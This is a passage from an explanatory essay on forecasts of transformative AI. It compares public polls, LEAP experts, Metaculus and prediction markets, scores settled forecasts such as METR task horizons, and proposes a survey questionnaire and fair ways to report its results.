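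News about AI could have changed both groups' views. The researchers' date for all tasks came forward by 13 years between 2022 and 2023 alone, which would narrow a gap that began with the public expecting earlier dates. To reverse the gap, the public's dates would have had to stay the same or move later. There is no sign of this in the broad questions, since in 2025 about half of Americans still expected expert-level AI within two years. The best evidence for an effect of news is the impact scale, on which the experts' lead over the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81 of a level in nine months. If it had always grown at that pace, the two groups would have had equal scores in about 2021, but nine months of change is weak evidence for a trend that far back.

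The form of the question is the most likely cause. In 2018 people gave the probability of an abstract event, and unsure people tend to answer near the middle of the scale. For HLMI within ten years, the middle was well above researchers' estimates, so unsure people looked optimistic. Many LEAP questions ask for a quantity and show today's figure, and unsure people tend to stay near that figure. Driverless cars made 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024, so anyone who stays close to that number looks pessimistic. The same lack of knowledge could therefore make the public seem to expect fast progress on one type of question and slow progress on the other.

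One LEAP result fits this account. An unsure person might give about a third to each of the three options in the question about votes. The public gave rapid progress 26%, closer to a third than the experts' 23%, and this was one of the few questions on which the public seemed to expect faster progress than the experts did. In the same round, the same people had seemed to expect slower progress than the experts on FrontierMath.

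The impact scale doesn't fit this pattern. Someone who spread their answer evenly over its six levels would give a 50% chance that AI's impact will at least equal electricity's and a 33% chance that it will at least equal the Industrial Revolution's. The public's answers were 43% and 22%, lower than both the even spread and the experts' answers. On this question, the public does seem to expect less of AI than the experts do.

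A single survey could settle how much of the reversal comes from wording by asking the same experts and the same members of the public the 2018 question about HLMI and a set of LEAP's questions in the same month. If the public expected faster progress than the experts on the first question and slower progress on the others, the wording would be responsible, because nothing else would differ. Nobody appears to have done this, but the public's answers to LEAP's AGI question would help. That question is about an abstract event, as the 2018 one was, so if the public's date were earlier than the experts' 2050, that would be strong evidence that wording is the cause.

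## Compare with forecasting platforms and with what has happened

A forecasting platform is a website that collects, combines and scores forecasts, with points or money at stake. Scoring improves forecasts of next month's events but does little for events decades away, and the people who use these sites are not a representative sample of any larger group. Journalists nonetheless often treat a platform's date as better informed than a poll of the public. Where events have already settled a question, readers can check both forecasts against the outcome instead of comparing them with each other.

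### How a platform makes one number

Anyone can join Metaculus, the platform that commentators on AI quote most. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, Metaculus merges its users' forecasts into a consensus and tracks each user's accuracy, which gives people a reason to come back and revise. When a question asks for a date, each user draws a curve showing how likely they think each date is. Metaculus combines the curves, giving recent forecasts more weight, and publishes the median date and the range that contains the middle half of the probability.

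A platform can also give more weight to users with good forecasting records. Suppose five people put the chance of an event at 10%, 20%, 30%, 60% and 70%. The plain median is 30%. If the last two have the best records and the platform counts them two and three times respectively, the weighted median is 60%. Pollsters also use weights, but to make their sample match the population. They might count a pensioner twice because the sample has too few pensioners, regardless of how much she knows about AI.

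In a prediction market, users trade a contract that pays one dollar if the event happens. At a price of 40 cents, traders can expect to gain by buying if they think the chance is above 40%, and by selling if they think it is lower. The price therefore settles near a probability that gives more weight to the views of people with more money at stake.

Forecasting platforms award points or money based on the outcome, so their questions have to define exactly what would count. The 2023 AIMS survey asked when "AGI" would arrive without defining the term, and a platform could not score forecasts on a question worded that way.

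### Metaculus's dates for AGI

Metaculus has two main questions about AGI, each requiring a single system to pass four tests. For "weakly general AI", the system must pass a fairly easy Turing test (convincing judges in conversation that it is human) and score 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences with pronouns that take common sense to interpret. It must also match the 75th percentile of students on the math section of the SAT, and explore all of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after at most 100 hours of play.

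The tests for "general AI" are harder. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test with sound and images, use a robot to assemble a complicated model car, answer 90% of exam questions correctly across dozens of subjects, with at least 75% in each, and solve 90% of interview-level programming problems on the first try.

In the second half of 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus for the arrival of weakly general AI was 3 September 2027, with the middle half running from September 2026 to November 2029. For general AI, the median was 8 November 2030, with the middle half running from March 2028 to October 2036. Each question had nearly two thousand forecasters.

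The forecast date for general AI has moved a great deal. The earlier rows of the table come from *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

| When forecast | 25% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | | about 2070 |
| Early 2025 | 2027 | 2031 |
| February 2026 | 2029 | 2033 |
| Second half of 2026 | March 2028 | November 2030 |

The median came forward by about 40 years over five years, moved back by two years, and then came forward again by about two. The Metaculus median for the weaker question has also moved in both directions. It once stood at 2026, the year in The Decoder's headline. Earlier in 2026 it was June 2028, and within a few months it came forward by more than nine months. Some of this movement must reflect news about AI, and some may reflect new users, since Metaculus doesn't re-interview a fixed panel as LEAP does.

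80,000 Hours considers Metaculus's detailed definition of general AI too strict, because robots lag behind other kinds of AI, and also too loose, because it doesn't test long projects or original scientific ideas. A system could pass all four tests and still be unable to do most office jobs from home. It could also prove theorems that no human mathematician has proved, and still fail because it lacked a robot that can build a model car. The definitions probably explain part of the 20-year gap between Metaculus's forecast of 2030 and the LEAP experts' forecast of 2050, since LEAP's definition leaves out physical work.

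Platform forecasts can also fail the consistency checks that apply to the public. On a third question, 357 Metaculus users gave a median of 28 months between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI. Adding 28 months to September 2027, the median for weakly general AI, gives January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI. A superintelligence should be able to pass the tests for general AI, so it shouldn't come first. Adding medians is only a rough calculation, and far fewer people answered this question than the other two, so individual users may not have contradicted themselves. But a reader who combines several figures from the same site can end up with a sequence of events that nobody there expects.

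### Why scoring does little for distant events

Scoring improves forecasts because forecasters learn from their mistakes and the site can give more weight to those with good records. Both require many results. A user who forecasts that general AI will arrive in 2040 gets only one result, and the points may matter little to her by then. Any good record she has comes from forecasting things like elections and economic figures, and 80,000 Hours points out that skill at those may not carry over to a distant, unprecedented event.

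Another problem with markets is that long bets tie up money. Suppose a trader puts the chance of AGI by 2040 at 50% and could earn 4% a year elsewhere. A dollar in 14 years is worth about 58 cents to her today (1 ÷ 1.04¹⁴), so a contract with a 50% chance of paying a dollar is worth 29 cents. She will buy either "yes" or "no" only below 29 cents, and "no" costs less than 29 cents only when "yes" costs more than 71. If the price of "yes" is anywhere between 29 and 71 cents, she has no reason to trade and so won't correct it. Some markets pay interest on stakes, which narrows the range.

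The other limit is that participants choose to take part, and 80,000 Hours notes that Metaculus users seem to be unusually interested in AI. People who think AGI is nonsense have little reason to forecast when it will arrive. An opt-in poll has the same weakness, but its pollster at least weights the sample to match the country's population.

Estimates can depend heavily on who is asked, even among proven forecasters using the same Metaculus definition of AGI. In a 2022 tournament, 33 superforecasters gave a median 25% chance of AGI by the late 2040s. In 2023, Samotsvety, a forecasting group whose members had thought much more about AI, gave about 28% by 2030. ChatGPT's release between the two forecasts explains some of the gap, but Samotsvety's members had also chosen to specialise in AI. A ten-year gap between the public's date and a platform's therefore doesn't show that the public is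 wrong by ten years, since forecasters with excellent records have differed by nearly twenty.

### Scoring a forecast: the Millennium Prize

Metaculus uses a logarithmic score, but researchers who compare groups of forecasters usually use the Brier score, which is easier to calculate:

Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst scores 1, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Researchers average the scores over many questions. A forecaster gets her best expected score by stating the probability she believes, so the rule doesn't reward exaggeration or excessive caution.

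In 2025, LEAP's experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous problems in mathematics with a million-dollar prize for each, and one of them is the Riemann hypothesis. The publication Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that in November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of it found with the company's AI, Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the software that checked the proof, certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The experts' score is

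(0.60 − 1)² = 0.16

Anyone who gave a lower figure did worse. A forecaster who said 40% would score 0.36, and one who said 20% would score 0.64.

The score of 0.16 doesn't reflect how early the proof came. The question covered 15 years and AI needed less than two, but the rule gives the same score for a proof in 2026 as for one in 2039. Suppose an expert who gave a 60% chance by 2040 thought a proof equally likely in every year until one appeared. That would imply a chance of only about 8.5% by the end of 2026, and on a question about that date she would have scored a much worse (0.085 − 1)², or 0.84. She was right that a proof would probably come but badly wrong about the timing, which is what people mostly want to know about transformative AI.

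### Task length: the groups separate

The forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon are close to settled. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures tasks by the hours a human expert would need, not the time the AI spends on them.

In the spring of 2026, LEAP's experts expected the record at the end of the year to be 3.4 hours, while superforecasters expected 3.5 hours and the public 3 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model passed the public's forecast on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, when METR measured it at 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

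METR published a new set of measurements on 20 November. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the newest models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length is doubling every 3.6 months. He doesn't give the success rate, which matters a lot. METR fits a curve to each model's results, and

80% horizon = 50% horizon × (1/4)^(1/β)

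where β is how steeply the model's success falls as tasks get longer. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) imply a β of about 0.6, which makes the 80% horizon a tenth of the 50% horizon. If the working week is a 50% figure, the 80% horizon would then be about 4 hours. With a β of 0.86 it would be 8 hours. On either assumption all three groups forecast too little, and the public was furthest out.

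However, the year-end forecasts can't show which group understands AI better, because the difference between the groups is much smaller than the uncertainty in the measurements. Getting from 3 hours to 3.5 takes about a fifth of a doubling, or less than a month at the current pace. METR found that other reasonable curves could raise the 80% horizon of recent models by as much as 100%. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that a systematic error in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, though the doubling time held up well.

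The forecasts for eight hours can be distinguished because they are years apart: 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Going from 3.1 hours to 8 takes about 1.4 doublings. The table shows when the record, starting from May 2026, would reach eight hours at different doubling speeds.

| Time per doubling | Eight hours reached |
|---|---|
| 3.6 months (the recent pace) | October 2026 |
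| 6 to 7 months (the pace from 2019 to 2025) | early 2027 |
| 8 years | 2037 |

The public's median could come true only if progress slowed to less than a tenth of its long-run pace. Superforecasters were the closest, but they were still probably at least a year too late.

The public's answer may be easier to defend as a forecast of how AI performs at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) converts another index of AI ability into an estimated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September. He compares this with data on how AI performs on real tasks inside companies, and his ratios put the horizon at about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Unlike most work, benchmark tasks have clear instructions and answers that a program can check. Someone who pictured an AI reliably doing a colleague's whole day of work may have had good reason to say 2037. But the question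 was about METR's benchmark, so the answer has to be scored against that benchmark.

### Everybody underestimated

The people who build and measure AI have made the same mistake. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR forecast that the 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that a new model had reached about 12 hours by early March, and that her forecast already looked much too low. If the working week that Faisal reports is a 50% figure, the horizon is ending the year near the top of her range.

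LEAP's experts made less accurate forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed in December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, so the forecast for 2030 came true almost five years early. But that score meant solving only five of 15 problems. The best earlier models had solved one each, and together they had solved three different problems, so AI improved less than the scores suggest. The institute had also found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three older benchmarks.

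These misses were all underestimates, so when the public's forecast for a benchmark is lower than the experts', recent experience suggests that the experts are closer and that both are too low. But AI has advanced fastest on these benchmarks, partly because developers can train on tasks with checkable answers. Raising forecasts in the same way may be wrong for driverless taxis or drug sales, where companies also have to deal with regulators, factories and customers.

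### Short-term questions

The public does better on ordinary questions than its record on AI would suggest. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that gives people and AI systems the same questions about events in the coming weeks and months. In *ForecastBench* (2024), Karger, Bastani and colleagues report a Brier score, where lower is better, of about 0.12 for the public's median forecast and about 0.10 for the superforecasters' median.

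A forecaster who is always equally sure, and whose probabilities match how often events happen, scores p × (1 − p), where p is the probability she gives to the likelier outcome. A score of 0.12 corresponds to being 86% sure and right 86% of the time, and 0.10 to being 89% sure and right 89% of the time. The superforecasters are modestly better than the public. The public's score is for the crowd's median forecast, in which individual errors partly cancel out, so a typical member would do worse alone.

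More recently, *AI forecasting in 2026* gives the superforecasters' median as 0.111 on two rounds of ForecastBench, against 0.108 for an AI system, but expresses doubt that such results prove the two equal. It also cites a score of 0.095 for the Metaculus crowd on 177 of that site's own questions. Metaculus's lower score doesn't show that its crowd forecasts better than the superforecasters, because the questions were different and easy questions give everyone a low score.

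Short-term accuracy is mild evidence that ordinary people can estimate probabilities sensibly when they have recent figures and a deadline they can picture, but they have neither when estimating when transformative AI will arrive.

### The 2018 public and the year 2028

The Americans who gave HLMI a 54% chance by 2028 may soon look better than the AI researchers whose averaged forecast reached 50% in 2061. Metaculus users give general AI, which has a different definition, more than a one in four chance by the end of 2028. The Brier score shows how little credit the public would deserve:

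| Stated chance of HLMI by 2028 | Score if it exists | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 54% | 0.21 | 0.29 |

If HLMI exists by then, the 54% forecast would score much better than a sceptic's 10%, but only 0.04 better than a 50% guess. People who had no idea and chose the middle of the scale would score nearly as well as people who foresaw it.

A single result can hardly separate informed forecasters from lucky ones. Suppose the right probability for each of many events is 60%, and one forecaster always says 60% while another always says 40%. Whenever an event happens, the first scores 0.20 better, and whenever it doesn't, she scores 0.20 worse. On average she gains 0.04 per question, but the gain varies by about 0.2 from one question to the next. For the average gain to be twice its standard error, the number of questions has to be about

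(2 × 0.2 ÷ 0.04)² = 100

These must be independent, and questions about AI are not. One surprisingly good model can settle a dozen of them in the same week.

The 2018 data allow a better test than the HLMI result alone. Zhang and Dafoe also asked for the chances, within ten years, of large cyber attacks and of widespread harm from AI or synthetic biology. After 2028, researchers could score each person who answered several of these questions by subtracting the average probability she gave to events that didn't happen from the average she gave to events that did. A person who said 80% to everything would get zero, however accurate her HLMI forecast was. A person who averaged 70% for the events that happened and 30% for the others would get 40 points. If the people who gave HLMI a high probability also scored well on the other questions, that would suggest they knew something. If they scored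 about zero, they probably expected everything to happen.

A pollster who doesn't want to wait could ask a random sample of the public when HLMI will arrive, along with dozens of questions that resolve within months, such as next spring's benchmark records. The Forecasting Research Institute plans something similar with LEAP, by finding its most accurate panellists and looking at what else they believe. If the accurate respondents gave consistently different HLMI dates from the inaccurate ones, their dates would deserve more weight than the overall median. If both groups gave the same dates, short-term accuracy wouldn't help us decide whose HLMI dates to believe.

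## Ask a better question and report the answer fairly

Many doubts about the 2018 survey remain because the researchers didn't ask people who chose the middle range whether they had an estimate at all, and didn't ask anyone whether HLMI would ever exist. A pollster running a new survey can ask both questions in well under a minute.

### A specimen questionnaire

Here is a short questionnaire for an online survey of 2,000 adults in early 2027. The pollster randomly splits the sample into halves A and B, which get different versions of question 3.

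1. Imagine AI that can do every job people do for pay today, including physical jobs such as nursing and plumbing. It does each job at least as well as a typical person who does it for a living, and costs no more. It doesn't matter whether anyone uses it. Would these count? (a) AI that writes excellent contracts but can't repair a sink. (b) AI that can do every job, in a country where the law allows only people to be judges.
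2. How likely is it that AI like this will ever exist? (A visible scale from 0 to 100, "It already exists" or "I don't know".)
3. Half A: How likely is it that AI like this will exist by the end of 2035? (The same scale or "I don't know".) Half B: Place these 20 tokens to show when you think AI like this will first exist, with more tokens where you think it's more likely. (By 2030, 2031–2035, 2036–2040, 2041–2050, 2051–2075, after 2075 or never. People can also choose "I don't know".)
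4. Was that a good estimate, or did you have no idea?
5. Half A, after some questions on other subjects: How likely is it that AI like this will exist by the end of 2050?

People who say in question 2 that such AI already exists skip the remaining questions, and the pollster records their probability as 100% for every year. A month later, the pollster invites 500 of the respondents to answer again.

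| Item | Rough time per person | What it buys |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Definition and check | 45 seconds | People estimate the same event, and the pollster learns how many misread it |
| 2. Will it ever exist? | 10 seconds | Separates people who expect it late from people who don't expect it |
| 3. Scale (half A) | 10 seconds | A probability, with fewer automatic answers of 50% |
| 3. Tokens (half B) | 60 seconds | A whole curve for each person, and the size of the format effect |
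| 4. Good estimate or no idea? | 5 seconds | The share of people with no estimate |
| 5. Chance by 2050 (half A) | 10 seconds | A check on consistency |
| Repeat interview | 100 seconds, for 500 people | Whether answers are steady |

The first interview takes 100 seconds on average, or about 56 hours for the whole sample. At the rate LEAP paid its public members, $8 for 29 minutes, paying respondents for that time would cost about $900, before the polling firm's charges.

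The definition mentions physical jobs because the Swedish respondents may have disagreed about whether robots counted. It compares AI with people who do each job rather than with the average person, who can't perform surgery. It doesn't mention companies working on such AI because mentioning them might lead people to expect it soon.

The right answers to the check are "no" for (a) and "yes" for (b), and many people will get at least one wrong. Crosetto and de Haan (2023), in *Comparing input interfaces to elicit belief distributions*, tested ways of entering a forecast on a screen. Only 37% to 49% of each group answered four questions about the instructions correctly on the first try, although they were experienced online workers who earned more for doing the task well. The pollster should show people the right answers and keep those who answered wrongly in the sample, because dropping them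 would probably leave a group that is better with numbers than the public.

Question 2 comes before any question about dates because its answer limits how high the probability for any year can be. This order may lead people to give lower figures afterwards, because they have just thought about "never."

*Measuring Subjective Probabilities* (Bruine de Bruin and Carman, 2018) provides the best evidence on which response scale to use. The study asked a national sample in the Netherlands for the chances of dying, catching flu and other health events. Some people typed a number, some clicked on a line from 0 to 100, and some used a line with a magnifier that appeared after the click. Both lines produced fewer answers of 0, 50 and 100 than typing did, especially among people with low numeracy, and answers on the lines also seemed to match people's health slightly better. People with high and low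 numeracy both rated the survey best when it used the plain line. Pollsters who use a line should not show a handle until the respondent clicks, so that nobody can record 50% by doing nothing.

The pollster asks Question 4 after every numerical answer, because people with no idea don't all say 50%. Asking it only after 50% could also teach people to avoid that answer when the pollster surveys them again a month later. A pollster who can add only one of these extra questions should choose Question 4.

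Splitting the sample makes each half's average less precise. Suppose 800 people in each half give a number and the standard deviation is 35 points. The margin of error is then 2.4 points for each half, compared with 1.7 if all 1,600 had used the same format. In return, the pollster can measure the gap between the two formats' averages to within about 3.4 points.

Half B doesn't need a version of question 5, since tokens can't produce a curve that falls. In half A, the pollster should put other subjects between the questions about 2035 and 2050, so that people don't simply raise the number they gave a moment ago. The pollster can also use the two answers to count how many people say 50% for both years.

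The repeat interview is the hardest part to arrange. If 375 of the 500 people answer, the share who stay within ten points of their first answer has a margin of error of about 5 points. The people who come back are probably more interested in the subject, so the result may overstate how steady the public's answers are. The interview is still worth paying for, and cutting the first sample from 2,000 to 1,500 would help fund it. That cut would widen the margin of error for the overall average only from 1.7 points to 2.0.

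### Ranges instead of points

Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2019), in *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?*, studied how many people have a range in mind when a survey asks them for one number. They asked 1,255 Americans, nearly all over 50 and none diagnosed with dementia, to estimate their chance of developing it, and then asked whether the answer was exact or rounded. People who had rounded could give a more exact number or a range, such as "between 30 and 40 percent". People who said "don't know" because they were unsure of the chances could also give a range.

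| Final answer | Share of people | Average chance |
|---|---|---|
| An exact number from the start | 34.8% | 25.5% |
| A rounded number, then a more exact one | 14.3% | 33.7% |
| A range | 46.5% | from 15.6% to 45.8% |

The remaining 4.4% gave no usable answer. The median range was 20 percentage points wide, and at least one in ten ranges was 80 points wide or more. The average for the whole group is 22% using the low end of every range and 37% using the high end. An ordinary survey would have reported a single average, without showing this 15-point gap.

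The results suggest that 50% isn't the only sign of a vague answer. Of the people who first answered 50%, 48% went on to give a range, hardly more than in the whole sample, and their ranges were no wider. This may still be consistent with the evidence that many answers of 50% mean "I don't know", because someone with no idea isn't rounding anything and so may call her 50% exact. Asking whether people rounded therefore measures something different from asking whether they had any idea, and a pollster with enough time should ask both.

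Asking people for a range before a single number may give more consistent answers. Among people who gave a number first and a range afterwards, 31% gave a range that didn't include their number. Among the 78 people who volunteered a range and then had to choose one number, fewer than 10% chose a number outside it. But those 78 people chose to start with a range, so only an experiment with a random order could confirm that asking for the range first helps.

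People also use ranges to express both their uncertainty and the variation in what they are judging. In *Capturing Richer Information* (2020), people gave wider ranges when the researchers hid more information from them, as one would want, but also when the things they were judging varied more. A question about AI should therefore make clear that the range is for the chance of arrival by 2035, not for the years in which it might arrive.

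Giving a range doesn't seem to require unusual ability. Giustinelli and her co-authors found no significant link between measured cognitive ability and the type of answer people gave. But more educated people were more likely to give a range, so comparing education groups could make the less educated look more certain than they are.

### Tokens and years

Tokens let people express a whole curve without working out probabilities. *Eliciting subjective probabilities in internet surveys* (2008) describes an early online version, in which people spread 20 balls across seven ranges to show what they expected from Social Security, the US state pension. Each ball stands for 5%, so the 20 balls always total 100%.

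In *Lay understanding of probability distributions*, 619 adults watched 100 numbers between 1 and 10 flash by, then predicted what a new sample would look like. Some used a drawing tool to place 100 virtual balls in ten columns, while others answered questions such as what the 26th-smallest number would be. Answers calculated from the balls' placement were exactly right 49% of the time, compared with 26% for direct answers.

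The number of ranges matters a lot. Crosetto and de Haan gave 372 people 15 or 45 seconds to copy a shape and scored the copies, with 100 for a perfect match.

| Way of entering the shape | Score with 7 ranges | Score with 30 ranges |
|---|---|---|
| A slider for each range | 70 | 26 |
| Typing a number for each range | 64 | 20 |
| Drawing a curve by clicking and dragging | 69 | 52 |
| Three handles on a ready-made curve, as on Metaculus | 48 | 48 |

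Copying a shape tests only whether people can enter what they have in mind. All participants used computers, so the results may not hold for people who answer on phones. But the results suggest that people can manage seven ranges with simple tools, and that the handles forecasters use on Metaculus are a poor choice for the public, since 98% of people using them made little or no progress on more than three of the 24 screens.

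The choice of ranges also influences the answers, as Becker, Duersch and Eife found in *Measuring Inflation Expectations* (2023). To measure this effect, a pollster could give one random quarter of the sample a set of years ending at 2075 and another quarter a set ending at 2150.

People also need to know how to use the tokens. *Experimental Investigation on the Elicitation of Subjective Distributions* reports that instructions brought people's estimates closer to the true value, whatever their numerical skills. It also found that a betting method gave more precise estimates than a graphical one, though the averages were similar, so graphical methods aren't always better. A practice question about tomorrow's weather would probably be worth the extra half minute.

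A pollster can instead ask fixed-probability questions, also called quantile questions. Zhu and colleagues found this form better for identifying good forecasters. When people named values, their accuracy in the middle three of five forecasting surveys explained 66% of the variation in their accuracy in the first and last surveys, compared with only 17% when they gave probabilities.

Quantile questions about AI work only if they open with a condition such as "Suppose AI like this will exist one day". The pollster then multiplies the chance for each year by the answer to question 2, as with the LEAP panel's AGI dates. If a respondent gives a 70% chance that such AI will ever exist, her overall chance reaches 50% only in the year by which she gives a 71% chance under that condition (50 ÷ 70), so the pollster would also have to ask for that year.

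Quantile questions are a poor choice for people with low numeracy. In the experiment with the flashing numbers, only about 40% of the people who stated values gave all seven in the right order, even though the questions ran from the smallest value to the largest. The plain scale has the best evidence for this group, and tokens are a reasonable alternative if the pollster explains them. Quantile questions are better for a panel of practised forecasters.

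### Three headlines for one result

Suppose half A gives these answers for 2035:

| Answer | People | Of these, had no estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 300 | 50 |
| Exactly 50% | 300 | 180 |
| Above 50% | 200 | 30 |
| "I don't know" | 200 | 200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 460 |

The median answer is 50%, with 30% of people answering exactly 50 and 20% saying "I don't know". In half B, the median is 40%, and about the same share had no estimate.

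A misleading headline would be "Half of Americans expect AI to do every job by 2035". It misreports a median probability as a share of people. Only 20% gave a figure above 50%, or 32% if we include the 120 people who stood by their 50%. The headline also replaces "could do" with "do", although the definition did not depend on whether anyone would use such AI.

In the sample, 46% had no idea when AI will match human workers, but the other 54% gave a number and called it a good estimate. Reporting that "Americans have no idea" is therefore too cautious. The median for the 54% who called their number a good estimate is also 50%, so the people with no idea didn't produce the result in half A.

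A fair headline would be "Nearly half of Americans can't say if AI will match all workers by 2035; the rest put the chance at 40–50%". It gives the share of people without an estimate as much prominence as the estimate, and it shows the gap between the two question formats. The first paragraph should explain that 40% and 50% are the medians from those formats, and that individual estimates vary much more.

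The gap between the two formats could come from people with no idea, which is a reason not to average the medians and print 45%. These people tend to say 50% on the scale, but they may spread the 20 tokens evenly over the seven ranges, which puts about six tokens, or 30%, on arrival by 2035. The pollster can test this by comparing the formats only among people who called their estimate good. If the gap disappears, the report can give one figure for that group. If it remains, people with real estimates are also responding to the format, and the report should give both figures.

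### Words or numbers

Editors often replace a probability with a word such as "likely". In one experiment, 1,202 adults in the United States and Canada read a forecast from an intelligence analyst about whether half of a group of displaced civilians would survive, or would die. Most of them had just seen a NATO table that defines "likely" as 60–90% and "unlikely" as 10–40%. The forecast gave the chance as a word, a range of numbers or both, and participants then estimated the probability the analyst had in mind.

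People who read only a word could hardly tell the forecasts apart, and their median estimates were close to 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely". They were six to nine times as likely to answer 50% as people who read numbers. Numbers alone worked as well as numbers with words. Among people who read words, those who looked at the table again just before answering did better than those who didn't, but still worse than people who had read numbers.

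The experiment may exaggerate how badly words convey probabilities. The forecast mentioned half of the civilians, and some people who read no other number may have answered 50% because of it. When the researchers left out answers of about 50%, the median estimates for both words fell inside NATO's ranges. The results still support printing "a 40% chance" instead of "unlikely". But when respondents answered in words, as in the poll in which 27% called human extinction from AI likely, a report should print those words, because nobody knows which numbers the respondents had in mind.

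Ranges can also mislead. *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* found that more numerate readers interpreted ranges more accurately overall but were more prone to assume that all values in a range were about equally likely. Anyone reporting a range should therefore also give the median and explain whether the range reflects differences between people's answers, one person's uncertainty or the effect of the format.

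### The figures to publish

Every report should include the full wording of the questions, the dates of the interviews, how the pollster found people, how many answered, and how it counted "never" and "already exists". It should also give the figures in this table, which continues the invented example.

| Figure | Invented survey |
|---|---|
| Median chance by 2035, in each format | 50% on the scale, 40% with tokens |
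| Range of the middle half of good estimates on the scale | 20–70% |
| Share who gave more than 50% | 20% |
| Share who said "I don't know" | 20% |
| Share who answered exactly 50%, and how many of them had no idea | 30%, of whom 60% had no idea |
| Median chance that it will ever exist | 75% |
| Share who said it already exists | 4% |
| Share who failed the check on the definition at first | 45%; leaving them out doesn't change the median |
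| Share who gave a lower chance for 2050 than for 2035 | 8%; leaving them out doesn't change the median |
| Share within ten points of their first answer a month later | 55% |

A newspaper won't have room for all of this, but the pollster can put it on one page and link to it. The pollster should also publish each person's answers without names, so other researchers can check what the summary leaves out, such as how many people said 50% for both 2035 and 2050.
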